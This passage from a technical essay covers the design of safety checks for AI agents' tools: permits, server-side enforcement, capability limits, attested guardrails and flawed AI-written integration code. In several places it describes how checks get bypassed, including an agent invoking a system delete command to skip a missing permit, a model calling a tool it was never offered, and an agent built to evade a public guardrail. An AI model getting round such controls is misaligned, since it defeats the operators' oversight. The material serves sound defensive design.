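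A simpler alternative is for the tool to contact the decision point itself each time. The developer then doesn't have to remember anything or pass along a permit, which fits Green and Smith's advice to build security into ordinary functions. A permit is more useful when a person approved the action earlier, or when the tool belongs to another organisation that shouldn't need to know the policy.

### Which losses the steps prevent

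| Kind of loss | What prevents it |
|---|---|
| Comparing a score with the wrong threshold | Named outcomes give the caller a verdict, and a threshold in the caller's code can't produce a permit |
| Merging "ask" with "allow" or "deny" | Required functions keep the outcomes apart, and the tool refuses an "ask" that nobody has approved |
| Treating an error as approval | Errors have their own function, and a failed check issues no permit |
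| Dropping an obligation | The tool carries it out before acting, as `delete_directory` does with the log |
| Never reading the verdict | The tool refuses to act without a permit |

Permits alone would stop every error in the table that leads to an unauthorised deletion. But if the agent's developer had ignored "ask", the tool would refuse uncertain requests. In the earlier worked example, blocking these requests instead of sending them to a reliable reviewer more than doubled the total loss. Named outcomes and required functions avoid that extra loss because they make the developer provide a way to ask.

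The redesign can't correct a bad policy or a reviewer who approves everything. It also needs testing, because `redeem` could have a bug. A canary contract that uses a harmless test directory as the marker would check that a denied deletion really fails.

### Advising the caller or enforcing at the server

In the original design, the application decided what to do with the policy check's advice. With permits, the tool server enforces the decision. AI providers use both approaches. OpenAI's moderation service flags a text, but the application can still show it. When Anthropic's classifier refuses a request before any output, even a carelessly written application, like the earlier summariser, has no output to show or save.

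Enforcing the verdict at the server also reduces the number of places where a mistake can happen. Suppose 20 applications use the same deletion tool, and each has an independent 5% chance of mishandling the verdict. The chance that at least one does is 64% ($1 - 0.95^{20}$). A check in the tool needs only one correct implementation, although a bug there would affect all 20 applications.

But the server often has less information than the application. OpenAI can't tell whether a violent film frame is going to an archive or a children's site, and a file server has no access to what the user asked the agent to do. The server should enforce rules that hold for every caller, such as never deleting the only copy of research data. Decisions that depend on the audience or the conversation require information from the application, so the provider has to supply a detailed signal and rely on the developer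 to use it.

### Taking the tool away

If an agent can't delete anything, the integration code has no deletion verdicts to mishandle. In OpenDev, the coding agent that Bui describes, the main agent can start helper agents with shorter lists of tools. A helper never sees the description of a tool outside its list. OpenDev also has a planning mode in which the agent can only read. Unlike a permission prompt, these limits don't rely on the judgment of a user who may be tired.

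OpenDev also shows how a default can change between layers of a program. If a developer defines a helper without a list of tools, the component that manages helpers gives it a fixed set of safe ones. The class underneath treats a missing list as permission to use every tool, which is how the main agent gets full access. A developer who created a helper directly from that class and forgot the list would therefore give the helper every tool.

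Besides hiding a tool's description, the program has to reject calls to any tool outside the list, because a model can name a tool it wasn't offered, as JARVIS's model did. Removing `delete_directory` also achieves little if the agent keeps a general shell.

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the compiler enforce such limits. Its agents act by writing short programs in Scala. Before a program runs, the compiler checks that it uses only the tools and data available at that point and returns the right kind of result. To use a file or a network, the program must hold a value called a typed capability. If no available capability allows deletion, a program that tries to delete something doesn't compile, even if an attacker's text led the model to write it.

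The compiler accepts or rejects each program as a whole. In one example, the model's code subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns a sentence where the caller needs a number. The compiler rejects the code before any of it runs, so the balance stays at 100. It also rejects a program that handles only some of the possible values of a result. The second step of the redesign had to imitate this protection in Python.

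This strictness had a modest downside. In a test of web research, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the programs, and the model needed an average of 0.7 retries per question. On a separate benchmark of 392 tool-use tasks, the agent solved 76%, about the same as an ordinary agent. But the compiler checks whether an action is authorized, not whether it is sensible, so if the developer gives the agent a capability to delete anything in the project, a program that deletes the wrong directory will compile.

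### Proof that a guardrail ran

Users of somebody else's agent can't inspect its code, so they have to trust the developer's claim that it has a guardrail. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, replace part of that trust with a cryptographic proof:

1. The developer puts a public guardrail, and the program that connects it to the agent, into a protected area of a computer that its owner can't alter unnoticed.
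2. The hardware computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of that code.
3. The developer loads the private agent, and the public program passes its inputs and outputs through the guardrail.
4. For each reply, the hardware platform signs a statement containing the fingerprint of the code and a hash of the request and the reply.
5. The user computes the same hashes from the public code and the conversation, and checks the signature.

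If the developer changes the guardrail or the reply, the hashes no longer match. The researchers changed the guardrail's code ten times, and the signed statement and the reply 100 times each. The user's check detected every change. The protected area made replies and guardrail checks 25% to 38% slower and needed a larger computer, which cost 19 cents an hour instead of one cent.

The proof does not show that the reply is safe. Llama Guard 3, the guardrail in the experiment, caught only 54% of unsafe content on one set of conversations, and 41% of its alarms were false. A dishonest developer can study the public guardrail and design an agent that gets past it. The agent might also exploit a flaw in the connecting program to avoid the guardrail altogether.

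The proof also does not show that the connecting program acts on the guardrail's result. In the NeMo Guardrails case, the detector ran correctly, but the framework did not act on its result. The hardware would have signed a valid statement for that version, because the public code ran exactly as written. An expert could find such a fault by reading the public code, but most users will rely on other people to look.

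### When AI writes the integration code

AI tools now write much of the code that connects services to applications, and they learned from the same examples that misled human developers. Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, asked two models to write Java programs that used security libraries for 12 purposes, including encryption and certificate checking. Of the programs that compiled and used the right library, 36.6% of GPT-5.5's and 58.5% of Llama 3.3's contained at least one known misuse. Every such program that Llama wrote to open a secure connection, check a host name or validate a certificate contained a misuse, and these are the same tasks that developers got wrong in 2012.

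A general instruction to write secure, modern code reduced misuse rates by 18.9 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 5.2 for Llama. Specific warnings worked much better for GPT-5.5. When the prompt described common misuses and how to avoid them, the researchers found no misuse in 1,016 of its programs, though Llama's rate was still 29.5%. The descriptions came from the list the researchers used to judge the programs, so the GPT-5.5 result shows only that the model could avoid mistakes it had been warned about. Providers of safety services could apply this finding by adding examples of incorrect code to their documentation, such as a test for `!= "deny"`, and explaining what goes wrong.

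GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning turned off, and neither model could test or revise its code. A current coding agent that does both may make fewer mistakes, but tests don't catch every security fault. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) analysed 170 cases in which AI agents' code passed the checks but didn't achieve the task's security purpose. In 52 cases, the agent had added a new vulnerability, and ten of those were passwords or keys written directly into the code. The paper's analysis covered only failures, so it doesn't measure how often agents make such mistakes.

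AI-generated code may also be more likely than human-written code to hide errors. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) compared 955 files attributed to AI with 955 human-written files of similar size in the same languages. An automatic scanner found 0.435 serious problems per AI file and 0.242 per human file. The largest difference was in code that catches an error and continues running, which the scanner flagged 263 times in the AI files and 185 times in the human files. Ambiguous return values, such as using "nothing" to mean both "not found" and "failed", were about equally common, at 30 and 32. If the pattern holds for safety checks, AI-written code would be especially likely to treat an error as approval. But the two groups may have contained different kinds of software, and the scanner follows fixed rules that can flag harmless code.

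Asking another model to review the code may not help. Parris's scanner reported 22 failed checks across three files, but a language model marked 17 of them as passing. This is a small sample from one model, and some of the scanner's findings may have been wrong.

A call to an invented function is easier to catch than an omitted check, because it usually causes an immediate error and an omitted check often doesn't. *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models* (Zhuo, He and colleagues, 2025) sorted 6,701 mistakes by three older coding models into four types: choosing the wrong function, inventing one, leaving something out and adding something unnecessary. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) also found invented functions, alongside mistakes that human programmers make, and found that general-purpose analysis tools missed subtle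 misuses.

Existing checks of AI integration code don't detect flattened verdicts either. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that detects nine poor practices in human-written code that calls models. It found at least one in 73.5% of 692 open-source projects. The nine include not pinning the model's version and not requesting structured output, both of which can damage a safety check, but none concerns how the program handles a verdict or a refusal.

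Designs that turn omissions into errors suit AI programmers particularly well, because a coding agent that leaves out `on_ask` gets an error message naming the missing function and can add it, much as LACUNA's agents correct code that the compiler rejects. But the agent might instead try to get around a missing permit by calling the computer's own delete command, which is another reason to keep the credentials in the tool server, where the generated code can't reach them.

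### Objections to stricter and richer interfaces

Detailed signals can help attackers. If a score falls from 0.9 to 0.7 after someone rewords a harmful request, they know they are getting closer, whereas they learn much less from "blocked". The application can log the category and score but show the user only the outcome and a reference number, which support staff can look up after a mistaken refusal. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that protection shouldn't depend on an attacker's ignorance of the design, though they acknowledged that some people saw secrecy as a way to make attacks harder. Their principle works best when security rests on a secret key. Since a classifier has no key and attackers are looking for its mistakes, there is a good case for keeping its scores private.

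Developers may also switch off strict defaults during testing and forget to restore them, as some did with certificate checks. Green and Smith accepted that developers need a testing mode. With permits, a test version of the decision point could approve everything but sign its permits with a test key that the real tool server would reject. A developer who forgot to switch back would then have an agent that couldn't delete anything, and would soon discover the mistake. But a testing mode doesn't help with false alarms in real use. If the check often blocks legitimate work, its users will look for a way around it, so the policy needs a trial period, like the one Kubernetes's `Audit` setting allows.

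Richer results take more work to handle, and the extra work can drive people away. In the experiment by Acar and colleagues, people who had to use Keyczar or the complicated library M2Crypto had about half the odds of completing the study that PyCrypto's users had. A safety interface can therefore offer a shortcut for simple programs:

```python
policy.run_if_allowed(action, run)
```

This runs the action if the verdict is "allow" and otherwise stops it and reports the reason. It is as easy to use as `is_safe` but errs toward blocking. It can't send an action to a person for review, but that doesn't matter if no reviewer is available, and the developer can switch to the full interface later.

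The hardest practical problem is adding an outcome after people have started using the interface. Suppose a new version of the library introduces "defer" and requires an `on_defer` function. Every existing call to `decide` would fail, including calls for harmless actions. If the function were optional, developers would forget to supply it.

The designer can avoid this by having each request list the outcomes that the caller's version of the library can handle. The service translates "defer" into "ask" or "deny" for older callers, and if it sends an unfamiliar value by mistake, the library passes it to `on_undecided`. The missing function then causes an error only when a developer upgrades the library, and that developer can add it. The translation must never make a verdict more permissive. If the new outcome is "modify", an old caller that can't change the action should receive "deny", because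 "allow" would run the version that the policy had rejected.
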